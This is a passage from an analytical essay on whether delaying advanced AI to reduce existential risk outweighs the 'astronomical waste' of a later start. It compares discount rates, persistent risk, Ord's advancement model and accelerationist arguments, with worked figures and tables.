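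Faster development could be a good trajectory change if it left later generations with better values or institutions. Beckstead allows for this when he counts economic growth among the broad strategies. An accelerationist who argues this way needs evidence about the lasting effects of growth, and the rate at which stars burn is irrelevant. Faster development could also change the trajectory for the worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that international agreements to slow the development of artificial general intelligence might give people more time to deliberate before they make irreversible decisions. It also suggests a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, which would deliberately incur the loss that Bostrom called astronomical waste.

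## Whether the comparison survives other assumptions about value and prediction

Bostrom's figure of ten million years assumes a very long future in which every year counts equally and value keeps adding up. Under these assumptions, λ, the annual loss from waiting, is about one in a billion. Some other assumptions raise λ more than a millionfold, so even a few years' delay must cut risk by a large amount to be justified. Others shrink the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion, which makes the distant future matter less compared with present poverty or disease but doesn't change the choice between speed and safety.

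### Discounting the future

A pure discount rate gives wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 1 percent a year, delaying everything from the first settlement onwards by a year makes all of it count 1 percent less. λ is then 1 percent, and one percentage point of risk matters about as much as one year of delay. The number of galaxies and the speed of settlement don't affect this result, because the delay reduces the value of the whole future by the same proportion.

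Discounting favours speed. If the chance of survival is 90 percent, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance above 99 percent.

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that "some degree of time-discounting" would leave his conclusion unchanged. He gave no rate, and he made the remark while arguing that the waste is enormous, before he turned to risk. He was right about the size of the waste. If settlement were a thousand years away, a 1 percent rate would shrink a year's loss of 10³⁶ digital lives to the equivalent of about 5 × 10³¹ lives today, which is still enormous. The comparison with risk is much more sensitive to the rate.

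| Pure discount rate per year | Weight of a death in 1,000 years, relative to one today | Delay worth one percentage point | Cut in risk that justifies ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 21,000 | 1 year | 10 points |
| 0.1% | 37% | 10 years | 1 point |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 years | 0.1 points |
| 0.001% | 99% | 1,000 years | 0.01 points |

Putting safety first is still good advice for delays of years or decades at 0.01 percent, but it is usually bad advice at 1 percent. Even at 0.01 percent, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only a century, instead of ten million years.

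Economists often discount the harms of climate change by several percent a year, as the philosopher David Thorstad notes in *High risk, low reward*. Part of that rate can usually be justified without discounting wellbeing itself, for instance because later generations will be richer and gain less from each extra dollar. Pure time preference does discount wellbeing itself, and many philosophers cannot see why the date of a death should affect how bad it is. At a pure time preference of 1 percent a year, a government burying nuclear waste should prefer a leak that kills 20,000 people in a thousand years to one that kills a single person now. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson warns that recent arguments against prioritizing the far future may "prove too much" in this way.

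Bostrom is less firm about discounting in a footnote than in his main text. He writes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting but may have to compromise if our actions could have infinitely many consequences. If two actions each lead to an infinite amount of good, adding up the good does not tell us which is better. This problem might be a reason to discount somehow, but it does not support a rate as high as 1 percent.

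### Risk that never goes away

Someone who gives future wellbeing full weight might still doubt that it will ever exist. If extinction risk stays at 0.2 percent a year for ever, civilisation will last 500 years on average (1 ÷ 0.002). Removing one percentage point of immediate risk then adds 1 percent of 500 years, or five years. Each year of waiting loses 0.2 percent of the future's expected value, since that is the chance that civilisation ends before the wait is over. The break-even delay for one percentage point is therefore also about five years. (This assumes a risk that continues whatever people build. A risk that AI would end is an additional cost of waiting for AI.)

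Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, turned this into an objection to the usual case for reducing existential risk, and he developed it further in *High risk, low reward*. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk is 20 percent a century, or about 0.2 percent a year, the future is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk without changing later risks would add only one century's worth of value, because the survivors would then face the same danger as before.

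A cut of one percentage point in this century's risk is worth 0.01 × *v* ÷ *r*. If the risk is 20 percent in every century, the cut is worth five years, and if it is 0.2 percent, the cut is worth 500 years. So the higher someone thinks the risk will be in every century, the less they should value a given cut in this century's risk, though people who give high estimates of existential risk usually conclude the opposite.

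Thorstad also considers futures in which each century is more valuable than the last. With a 20 percent risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century if value is constant, and about 60 centuries if value grows with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space. The difference matters for Thorstad's question of whether reducing existential risk is astronomically better than, say, relieving poverty. But faster growth increases the losses from a late start and from extinction by the same factor, so λ stays at 0.2 percent and the choice between speed and safety is unaffected.

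Persistent risk therefore lowers the stakes and shifts the balance towards speed, though less than a 1 percent discount rate does. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would need to reduce risk by about two percentage points. Delay is worth more if people use the time to make civilisation permanently safer. Lowering the annual risk from 0.2 to 0.18 percent for good would extend the expected future from 500 to 556 years, which would justify about 50 years of delay. However, Thorstad finds it implausible that anything we do now could change the risk in very distant centuries.

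He makes a related complaint about how people measure risk. According to an EA Forum *Summary* of another of his papers, leading models leave out relevant parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. Bostrom's "single percentage point" is open to a similar complaint because it refers to the chance that humanity will eventually settle space and use what it settles. If risk continued at 0.2 percent a year, civilisation would have practically no chance of lasting a billion years. Raising that chance to even 1 percent would mean bringing the annual risk down to about one in 200 million and keeping it there, which is a much larger achievement than preventing one disaster this century.

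#### Whether the danger will pass

The usual reply is that risk will not stay this high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations enter a dangerous period when they acquire powerful technology, and that those which learn to control it survive. Thorstad calls this the "time of perils" hypothesis and agrees that it could rescue the case for reducing risk if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century for two centuries and 0.1 percent a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries of human existence. If the danger lasts for 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent daily chance of dying this weekend with someone who has the same daily chance all year. The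 first person has good reason to focus on surviving the weekend, but the second might do better to enjoy the time left.

In the two-century case, survivors can expect about 100,000 years of safety, so λ falls to roughly one in 100,000. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of about a thousand years, provided the delay does not prolong the dangerous period.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how greater wisdom would reduce risk by the enormous factor required. He argues that even if all countries acted as one, they would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as a country with 5 percent of the world's population has now. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk at only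 one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars might not be safe from an engineered pandemic or a hostile superintelligence.

Thorstad takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic argument more seriously. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well will spend more and more on safety and drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that in this model consumption causes the risk, whereas the risks that worry people most come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to deflect one towards it. And countries have little incentive to pay for safety that mostly benefits others, so they may not allocate resources well.

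He sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. A footnote explains that this raises too many questions for a single paper. The omission is a large one for decisions about AI, because Bostrom, in his early case for building superintelligence soon, relied on its power to remove other dangers.

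Even a small chance that the danger will pass is enough to reject the five-year figure. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that risk stays at 0.2 percent a year forever and a 1 percent chance that it soon becomes negligible and civilisation lasts a billion years. The expected length of the future is then about ten million years, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. A one-year delay still loses only one year, so λ is one in ten million and one percentage point of risk is worth 100,000 years of delay. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) makes the general point that when we do not know the discount rate, the lowest possible rate comes to dominate over long periods. To keep the expected future below a thousand years, Thorstad's pessimist would need to put the chance of a billion-year future below one in two million. Thorstad's objections to the time of perils hypothesis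 are good reasons for doubt, but they don't justify that much confidence.

This averaging is harder to use against a pure discount rate, because the uncertainty there is about ethics. Far more is at stake if the far future counts in full than if it is discounted, so the first view would dominate the average even for someone who thought it unlikely to be true. Tarsney notes that philosophers disagree about whether to weigh moral theories against each other in this way.

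### If value levels off, turns bad or keeps doubling

Bostrom allows that some kinds of value may level off as the population grows. Diversity might be valuable, for example, and each additional billion people would add less of it. He thinks the conclusion holds as long as some significant part of the total value keeps increasing with the population.

If all value grew more slowly as the number of lives increased, the case for putting safety before speed would be stronger. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and the supercluster could support perhaps 5 × 10⁴⁵ digital lives over five billion years, which is almost 35 tenfold increases. Suppose each tenfold increase adds the same amount of value. A one-year delay then loses one five-billionth of the lives but only about one part in 400 billion of the value, because the lost lives are the ones that add least. Extinction would lose all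 the tenfold increases, including the first few, which add much more value per person. λ is therefore about 80 times smaller than if every life counted equally. A strict upper limit on total value has a similar effect, since a civilisation that starts late can still come very close to the limit.

Levelling off lowers the stakes, because thirty-five steps is not an astronomical number. Someone who values the future this way could reasonably put helping people alive today ahead of both survival and settlement.

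A total utilitarian who was sure that the future would be bad on balance would welcome delay, but would also not want to improve humanity's chance of survival. The break-even formula would not apply, because it depends on survival being good and delay being bad. The only work on the long-term future still worth doing would be to make that future better or smaller.

The good and the bad might also nearly cancel out. Tarsney suggests that civilisations could drift between good and bad institutions or values over long periods, so that the average value of a surviving civilisation is close to zero. He finds an almost exact balance implausible because it would require an odd coincidence, but he thinks the possibility deserves study. If the future were worth 1 percent of what an optimist expects, the stakes would be a hundred times lower, but λ would not change.

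Improving the future would become much more important, however. If a surviving civilisation has a 50.5 percent chance of being very good and a 49.5 percent chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 1 percent of the best case. Raising the chance of the good outcome by one percentage point triples that value. Someone with this view should accept a very long delay if it made a good outcome even slightly more likely.

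#### Exponential growth

One assumption about growth would reverse Bostrom's result. Suppose that value grows by 2 percent a year from the start of settlement until a fixed end date billions of years away. Most of the value then arises near the end, when a civilisation that started a year late is still a year behind. It loses about 2 percent of the total, so cutting extinction risk by one percentage point justifies only six months' delay. In the extreme case where starting one second sooner doubled the total, people should accept almost a 50 percent chance of extinction to do so.

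Physical limits rule out growth of this kind for anything that needs matter and energy. At 2 percent a year, ten billion minds would become 10³⁸, Bostrom's figure for the whole supercluster, in about 3,300 years, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy alone. Thorstad makes the same point about income, which at 2.1 percent annual growth would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars per person within 110 centuries. A civilisation might grow exponentially for a while, but once it hit the limit of its resources, it could expand only as fast as it could reach more. From then on, starting a year late would leave it one year behind in a process that lasts for billions of years, so λ is tiny again.

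Value could keep doubling forever only if it needed hardly any resources. The largest number a computer can store doubles with each binary digit added to its memory, so someone who valued large numbers for their own sake could expect value to grow exponentially and would have a reason to hurry. Hardly anyone has such values, but a person who strictly maximises expected value cannot ignore the possibility of endless doubling, because the total would be so large that even a minute chance of it would outweigh everything else. Equally strange possibilities favour safety. If time travel turned out to be possible, survivors could perhaps settle the universe from its beginning, and nothing would matter more than surviving long enough to discover it. Nobody can say which of these possibilities is more likely, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether to hurry or to put safety first.

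### Predicting a billion years ahead

Barnett objects to basing policy on the distant future at all. Economists have plenty of data on housing and still disagree about what a housing law will do over twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because of a calculation that it would bring benefits over the next billion years, and Barnett thinks we should treat AI the same way. Anyone who wants to slow AI down for the sake of the far future would have to show that the delay would permanently improve that future. If the delay only postpones much the same transition, its effects will eventually fade.

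Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, takes a similar view of everything more than a billion years away. He shows how easy it is to construct a calculation that supports an appalling conclusion. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into lowering extinction risk from 2 percent a century to 1.9 percent for the next 10,000 years. The war then raises humanity's chance of surviving that period from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel uses this example to argue that we cannot tell whether such a story is any less reliable than the stories people tell in favour of reducing existential risk.

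The main long-term effect of extinction is easier to predict than that of a housing law, because an extinct species does not come back. Predicting what a housing law will do in a thousand years would require tracing how prices, migration and later laws respond to it and to one another. For extinction, the difficult forecast is whether people will survive the next few decades, which is about the same period as the forecasts Barnett relies on when he expects AI to bring faster medical progress. Schwitzgebel concedes that if we could obliterate the Earth, it would be reasonable to expect the distant future to be worse as a result.

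This reply does not show that delaying AI would make extinction less likely. It also assumes that nothing would replace humanity, but Barnett expects that AI systems would.

Tarsney builds both kinds of uncertainty into a model. He compares spending a million dollars on health programmes in poor countries with spending it on research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. The health programmes provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. For the research, Tarsney assumes that if humanity devoted all its labour for the next thousand years to surviving that period, its chance of doing so would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this estimate far too pessimistic.

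The benefit of survival lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether humanity got through the first thousand years. For example, humanity might die out later for some other reason, or another intelligent species might have evolved to take its place if it had died out. If settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around an average star, the research does more good than the health programmes as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once in 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, they have to happen less often than about once in 80 million years. Tarsney thinks the first condition is plausible but not obvious, and the second very demanding.

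These thresholds apply to a donor choosing between causes. Nullifying events affect the choice between speed and safety much less, because they also cut short the benefits of an early start. With one nullifying event every 7,400 years, Tarsney's research does no more good than the health programmes, yet λ is only 0.0135 percent. At that rate, lowering risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 74 years, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered risk by at least about 0.14 percentage points.

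As with persistent risk, uncertainty strengthens the case for the far future. Tarsney shows that a one-in-a-thousand chance of interstellar settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events then happen at most once in a million years, is enough to make the research about 47 times better than the health programmes. But he is uneasy that this result depends on minute probabilities of enormous benefits, and he calls the willingness to follow such reasoning wherever it leads "fanaticism". The probabilities are minute largely because a million dollars can do so little. A government or an international agreement that slowed AI for ten years might change the risk by whole percentage points, and a 1 percent chance that civilisation becomes very safe is far too large to ignore on these grounds.

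Someone who still thinks the far future is too unpredictable to guide policy also has to disregard unused starlight. The claim that a year's delay now means 10³⁶ fewer lives is a forecast about billions of years, and it depends on the effect of a one-year head start never fading. Accelerationists who accept Barnett's objection therefore cannot appeal to astronomical waste, and Barnett does not. He would delay AI by a year to reduce extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not by a decade to reduce it by one. Those answers imply a λ somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent a year, and the loss from delay that he has in mind is the deaths of people now living.

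## When earlier progress makes the future better or worse

The block of flats would stand for 100 years whether or not anyone lived in it, so each empty year lost a year's rent. If instead wear from tenants brought the building down 100 years after they moved in, opening a year late would lose nothing, because the owner would still collect 100 years' rent, starting and finishing a year later. Most of the estimates of λ so far have treated civilisation like the building in the first case. If it is more like the building in the second, a year's delay may lose nothing.

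Ord analyzes both cases in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. He represents humanity's future as a curve whose height at any moment is the value humanity is producing then, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. For a classical utilitarian, the height is total happiness minus total suffering at that time, but someone else could include art or knowledge. The model requires only that value can be assigned to particular times and added up. Ord does not discount value for occurring later.

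Ord calls a change an "advancement" if it makes every later stage of progress arrive earlier by the same amount of time, δt. An advancement shifts the rest of the curve left, and a delay shifts it right. A delay is good in almost exactly the cases where an advancement would be bad.

### Fixed and progress-dependent end dates

Imagine a future that lasts only five years. Humanity produces 1 unit of value in the first year, 4 in the second, and 10 in each of the remaining three.

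| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 44 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 34 |

Getting a year ahead always means skipping the first year, which is worth 1. If the end date is fixed, humanity gets an extra year at the final level, worth 10, for a net gain of 9. If the end comes a year sooner, nothing replaces the skipped year, so humanity loses 1.

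The same reasoning works for a curve of any shape. An advancement removes a strip of width δt from the start of the curve, with a height of about *v*₀, the present value per year. A fixed end date adds a strip of the same width at the other end, with a height of about *v*ₑ, the final value per year. So:

fixed end date: gain ≈ (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × δt

progress-dependent end date: loss ≈ *v*₀ × δt

Ord finds that these approximations are accurate to within 5 percent for an advancement of up to a year, provided that value changes by less than 5 percent a year at both ends. He thinks even a one-year advancement would be very hard to achieve, perhaps requiring as much effort as everyone alive puts into a year's work.

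The second result is easy to miss because people are better off at first. In the last row of the table, the first two years improve and only the fifth gets worse. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that gets steadily better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Skipping ahead in this way makes things worse overall unless the present has negative value. Someone who thinks the suffering on factory farms outweighs everything good in human lives would be glad to skip a year of the present, even if the end then came a year sooner.

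Ord's examples of fixed endings are the Sun burning out, an asteroid impact and a supervolcano. His progress-dependent endings include nuclear war, using up resources too early and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. The clearest case would be an invention that always destroys its inventors soon after they discover it. He does not estimate which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he is not arguing that advancing progress is bad. Historians have shown how much progress has improved people's lives, but Ord argues that this evidence does not show whether progress also brings the end closer. Economists often overlook the problem because their models assume a future that never ends. In those models, each generation can gain by taking improvements from the next, and no generation ever has to go without, which Ord compares to a Ponzi scheme.

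If the end date is fixed, λ is (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) divided by the value of the whole future. For a civilisation that spends nearly all of a billion years on a high plateau, that is about one in a billion, as in Bostrom's comparison. If the end date instead depends on progress, λ is slightly negative, because waiting a year adds another year like the present. Delay then causes no astronomical waste, since civilisation gets just as many years at full scale, only later.

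Starlight fits the first case, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. A civilisation that lived on stored matter and energy would be closer to the second case. If it started using its supplies later, they would run out later, so it would lose mainly the galaxies that moved out of reach during the delay.

### Why a longer future does not strengthen the case for haste

If the plateau in the example lasted eight years instead of three, the future would be worth 85 units instead of 35. Getting a year ahead of a fixed end date would still gain only 9 units, because it would still replace a year worth 1 with a year worth 10. Now suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving to have either future. Raising that chance to 81 percent would add 0.35 units to the expected value of the shorter future and 0.85 to that of the longer one. Reducing existential risk gains a share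 of the future's total value, so the benefit grows with the length of the future.

Ord's comparison agrees with the break-even rule. In a million-year future with a long plateau, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. For the advancement to be worth more, value would have to be far higher at the end than on average.

Value might also fall as the stars die. If it dropped from 10 to 2 before a fixed end, a permanent one-year advancement would gain only about 1 unit, while one that lasted until the peak and then faded would gain 9. Ord notes that Bostrom's 2003 paper concerns this temporary kind, in which humanity reaches its full size sooner but the stars die no earlier or later than they otherwise would.

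Ord uses "speed-up" only for a lasting change in the rate of progress, though people often use it for any advancement. With a 1 percent speed-up, humanity does in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so it gets further and further ahead of where it would have been. If the end date depends on progress, the speed-up shortens the future by about 1 percent. A million-year future would lose roughly 10,000 years of average value, whereas a one-year advancement would remove one year at the present level. If the end date is fixed, a speed-up helps to the extent that yearly value at the end exceeds the average. On a long plateau the two are nearly equal, so the gain is small.

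Ord suspects that lasting speed-ups are rare, because somebody else would usually have made the same breakthrough later. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably made it start earlier without changing the long-run rate of progress. The same is probably true of a company that hurries AI today. If rivals would have built it a year later, everything that follows arrives only one year earlier, even if AI greatly accelerates research.

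### Whether earlier AI brings the end forward

If superintelligence kills everyone, launching it a year earlier brings human extinction forward by a year. If humanity survives, an earlier launch brings the benefits forward without bringing the end forward. Humanity may then last until the stars burn out, and that date does not depend on when AI arrived.

Suppose the transition risk, meaning the one-off risk of catastrophe when superintelligence is launched, is 20 percent whenever the launch happens. Suppose also that a surviving civilisation lasts a billion years and produces 1,000 times as much value each year as we do now. If a year at our current level is worth 1 unit, launching a year sooner gives up 1 unit and has an 80 percent chance of adding a year worth 1,000, for an expected gain of 799. Even if the risk were 99 percent, the expected gain would be 9. So for a total utilitarian,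 a high risk is not in itself a reason to wait if the risk will be just as high next year.

But survival in this example is worth a trillion units. If an extra year of preparation cut the transition risk by one in a billion, it would add 1,000 units, which is more than the head start is worth. The effect of waiting on the chance of surviving the launch therefore matters much more here than whether the end date is fixed.

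What counts as the end also matters. MacAskill, commenting on Ord's chapter in *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, points out that human survival matters less if a civilisation of nonhuman origin would use the same resources and be similarly good. Ord tells another commenter that his curves track only the value humanity affects, and that on many measures they would fall to zero when humanity dies out. If AI successors had valuable lives, a curve that counted them would continue past human extinction, so an AI takeover might not be an end date.

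### Which kinds of progress to advance

Ord gives one exception to the result for progress-dependent endings. An advancement could be good if it let humanity skip some risk. Suppose humanity runs a small risk of destroying itself each year it spends at its present stage of development. Moving on a year sooner would avoid one year of that risk, even if all the later dangers arrived a year earlier. Since the whole future is at stake, avoiding the risk could easily be worth more than the skipped year. The exception does not cover a danger that humanity has to pass through once, however quickly it gets there.

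Faster progress might also bring protection against natural disasters sooner. In the essay for Forethought, Ord doubts that this is enough to support the general case for progress, because natural extinction risk is small and progress seems to be creating larger risks. He estimates the natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million per year. That is still a thousand times Bostrom's annual loss from waiting, so gaining protection from asteroids a year earlier could matter far more than starting to use starlight a year earlier. But Ord's estimate of total existential risk is more than a thousand times his estimate of natural risk, and nearly all of it comes from human activity, so a slight increase in human-caused risk would cancel the benefit.

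He is more hopeful about advancing some kinds of progress ahead of others. Defensive technology and collective wisdom could lower existential risk, and moral progress could improve the values that guide humanity if those values later become very hard to change. These effects last, like Beckstead's trajectory changes, so they could easily matter more than reaching every stage a little sooner. For AI, this would mean speeding up safety research and the development of institutions to control the technology, without necessarily bringing superintelligence forward.

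If advancing everything together would be harmful but advancing some parts would help, then advancing only the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. Ord accepts that this might even be a reason to delay scientific, technological and economic progress.

Biology is a practical example. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it will enable terrorists to design deadly viruses sooner. He estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. If there were no risk of ending civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15 percent of people a year, and the forecasts he trusts most are well below that.

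Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people, about half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with good records on short-term questions, debated the risks. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, which uses the specialists' figures, faster science is a mistake if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, which Clancy leans towards, the threshold would be far higher, at about 14,000 years if it rose by the same factor of 140. A total utilitarian who expects a billion-year future would value it far above either threshold, and so would have good reason not to speed up science indiscriminately.

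Clancy leaves out risks from AI itself, partly because companies outside the academic system are driving AI progress. But AI appears in his opening scenario, where a philanthropist's grant makes academic science more efficient and terrorists get engineered viruses sooner. Without the grant, AI, which is advancing separately, might have produced defences before the viruses arrived. The grant does harm because it speeds up the weapon but not the defence. A model that shifts all progress together cannot represent this difference.

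Choosing between kinds of progress may be difficult. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann thought that attempts to separate military science from open science worked for perhaps half a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable now if AI is about to transform society. This is reasonable if the defence is only a few years behind the weapon, but a few years would not help much if the defence were decades away.

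### Replies from defenders of progress

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* argues that we should act as though the end date were fixed, because futures with a fixed end date probably contain most of the value. A civilisation that destroys itself has probably not spread far through space and may have been badly governed. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, it makes sense to do what would help in the more valuable kind.

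Ord's formulas make this precise. If *p* is the chance that the end date is fixed, an advancement has a positive expected value when

*p* × *v*ₑ > *v*₀

If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a fixed ending need only be slightly more than 10 percent likely to favour speed. The essay concludes that we should slow down if progress-dependent endings are 15 times as likely as fixed ones and futures with fixed endings are 10 times as valuable. The formula gives the same result if "10 times as valuable" compares final years with present ones. For a civilisation spread across galaxies, though, *v*ₑ might be billions of times *v*₀, and even a tiny chance of a fixed ending would favour speed.

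This is a good reply to the bare claim that progress might make the end come sooner. But it works only if progress leaves *p* unchanged, and the essay concedes that going faster may make humanity more likely to destroy itself, since people in a hurry are often less reflective and more careless. If the future would otherwise be very long, even a tiny fall in the chance of survival would cancel the benefit of faster progress.

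A commenter in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a thread on a forum for supporters of progress, objects that Ord seems to assume a zero discount rate. Discounting can reverse his result. At 5 percent a year, the five-year future that ends early scores higher than the unchanged one, because the gains in the first two years outweigh the loss in the fifth. Ord answers that progress would then be good only because society cares less about the people who live at the end, which he compares to robbing tomorrow to pay for today. Another participant points to economic models in which growth lowers existential risk. If those models are right, progress would lengthen the curve as well as shift it.

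Ord also grants that his argument does not show that stagnation is better than progress. If progress is fragile and might stop altogether, protecting it could be worthwhile even if humanity eventually brings about its own end and progress makes that happen sooner.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more sceptical. In *How useful is “Progress”?* (2013), he argues that speeding up progress changes how soon we reach a given future, but not which future we reach. He also expects quality of life to plateau eventually, so that people in the distant future will be about equally well off however fast we progress now. Ord replies that a civilisation spread over billions of billions of worlds would still gain an enormous amount from one more year at its plateau. He thinks a plateau is plausible, though humanity might not survive long enough to reach one. A plateau would make reducing existential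 risk more important than hastening progress, but faster progress would be harmful only if it also made humanity end sooner.

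## What accelerationists take from the argument

Few accelerationists cite *Astronomical Waste* as a reason for speed. Barnett discusses the paper only to reject its reasoning, and the founding notes of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the best-known movement for faster AI, never mention Bostrom. But the movement shares his premise that the universe's unused energy is an enormous missed opportunity. Accelerationists also have other reasons for haste, some unrelated to space.

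### The movement and its texts

A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism" in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. *Forbes* revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), Verdon had by then co-founded Extropic, an AI chip company.

Verdon and a colleague set out the movement's ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They argue that life arose because matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture free energy (energy able to do useful work) and turn it into entropy. Intelligence helps living things find more of this energy. They call capitalism a form of intelligence too, because markets direct resources to the organisations that use them well. They want people to follow this "will of the universe" by building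 larger and smarter civilisations that capture ever more energy.

Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, so accelerationists think civilisation has to spread to the stars, and they expect it to leave biological bodies behind to do so. They declare "no particular allegiance" to biology, so they would see less loss in AI replacing humanity. They also dismiss the worry that intelligent machines might lack consciousness, because they think such "zombies" would lose to conscious minds in evolution.

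Bostrom cares about wasted energy because it could have supported worthwhile lives, whereas Verdon prefers to measure progress by energy itself. In a December 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he says that effective altruists count "hedons" (units of pleasure), while e/acc counts energy because it is objective and hard to game. He wants humanity to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use as much power as their planet receives in sunlight (type I), the whole output of their star (type II) or that of their galaxy (type III). Counting energy instead of lives leaves λ unchanged, so it does not strengthen the case for speed.

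Verdon comes closest to Bostrom's premise when Fridman raises the unintended consequences of AI. He answers that we also have to consider the opportunity cost, and that we have a responsibility to the future people a larger civilisation could support. But he describes the alternative as a "hard cutoff" in which we never create the technology. That would be permanent stagnation, which loses far more than a ten-year delay. When Fridman asks about a middle ground between a cutoff and full speed, Verdon replies that the market will supply the caution.

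He also cites the possibility of aliens as a reason for urgency, since a more advanced civilisation could disrupt ours. Alien rivals would raise λ, but to at most about one in 130 million, based on Hanson and colleagues' estimates of when we might meet one.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for speed without relying on space settlement. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023 (Fortune, 2023), he writes that any slowdown of AI will lead to deaths. His examples of deaths that AI could prevent range from car crashes to pandemics, and he calls allowing such deaths by preventing the AI "a form of murder" (TechRadar). These are deaths of people now living, so they could be a sufficient reason to hurry even for someone with no interest in settling other galaxies.

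### The charge of misreading

Critics say accelerationists stop reading before the third section of Bostrom's 2003 paper, where he turns from the benefits of developing technology sooner to existential risk. Without that section, the paper appears to argue for speed, but Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more.

There is little sign that accelerationists have misread "Astronomical Waste" as a case for speed. "Astronomical Waste" states in its abstract that the lesson is to maximise safety, not pace, and accelerationists who don't cite the paper may never have read it. The charge works better as a criticism of their reasoning. Anyone who counts the lives that a year's delay would prevent must also count the far larger number that extinction would prevent, so an accelerationist needs a further claim about risk to justify speed.

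### If the risk from AI is close to zero

Verdon also gives an existential catastrophe from AI a "zero or near zero probability", as quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Others in the field disagree. Fortune (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the odds of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told the magazine that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

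Suppose Verdon is right and the risk is very low. If λ is one in a billion, a year's delay is still worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. The lower the initial risk, the larger the share of it the delay must remove.

| Existential risk from AI | Share of that risk a one-year delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
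| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | all of it |

Even if the risk is only 0.1 percent, a year of safety research would only have to remove a millionth of it to justify the wait. The risk would have to be below about one in a billion before no reduction could justify a year's delay, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence. Someone who is 99 percent sure that the risk is zero, and sees a 1 percent chance that Hinton's lower figure is right, faces an average risk of 0.1 percent.

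A shorter future would make the test easier to pass, because λ would be higher. But Verdon cannot easily assume a shorter future, since a galaxy-wide civilisation would need at least 100,000 years just to cross the galaxy.

So an accelerationist who cares about astronomical waste also has to show that delaying AI development would have practically no effect on existential risk, or would increase it.

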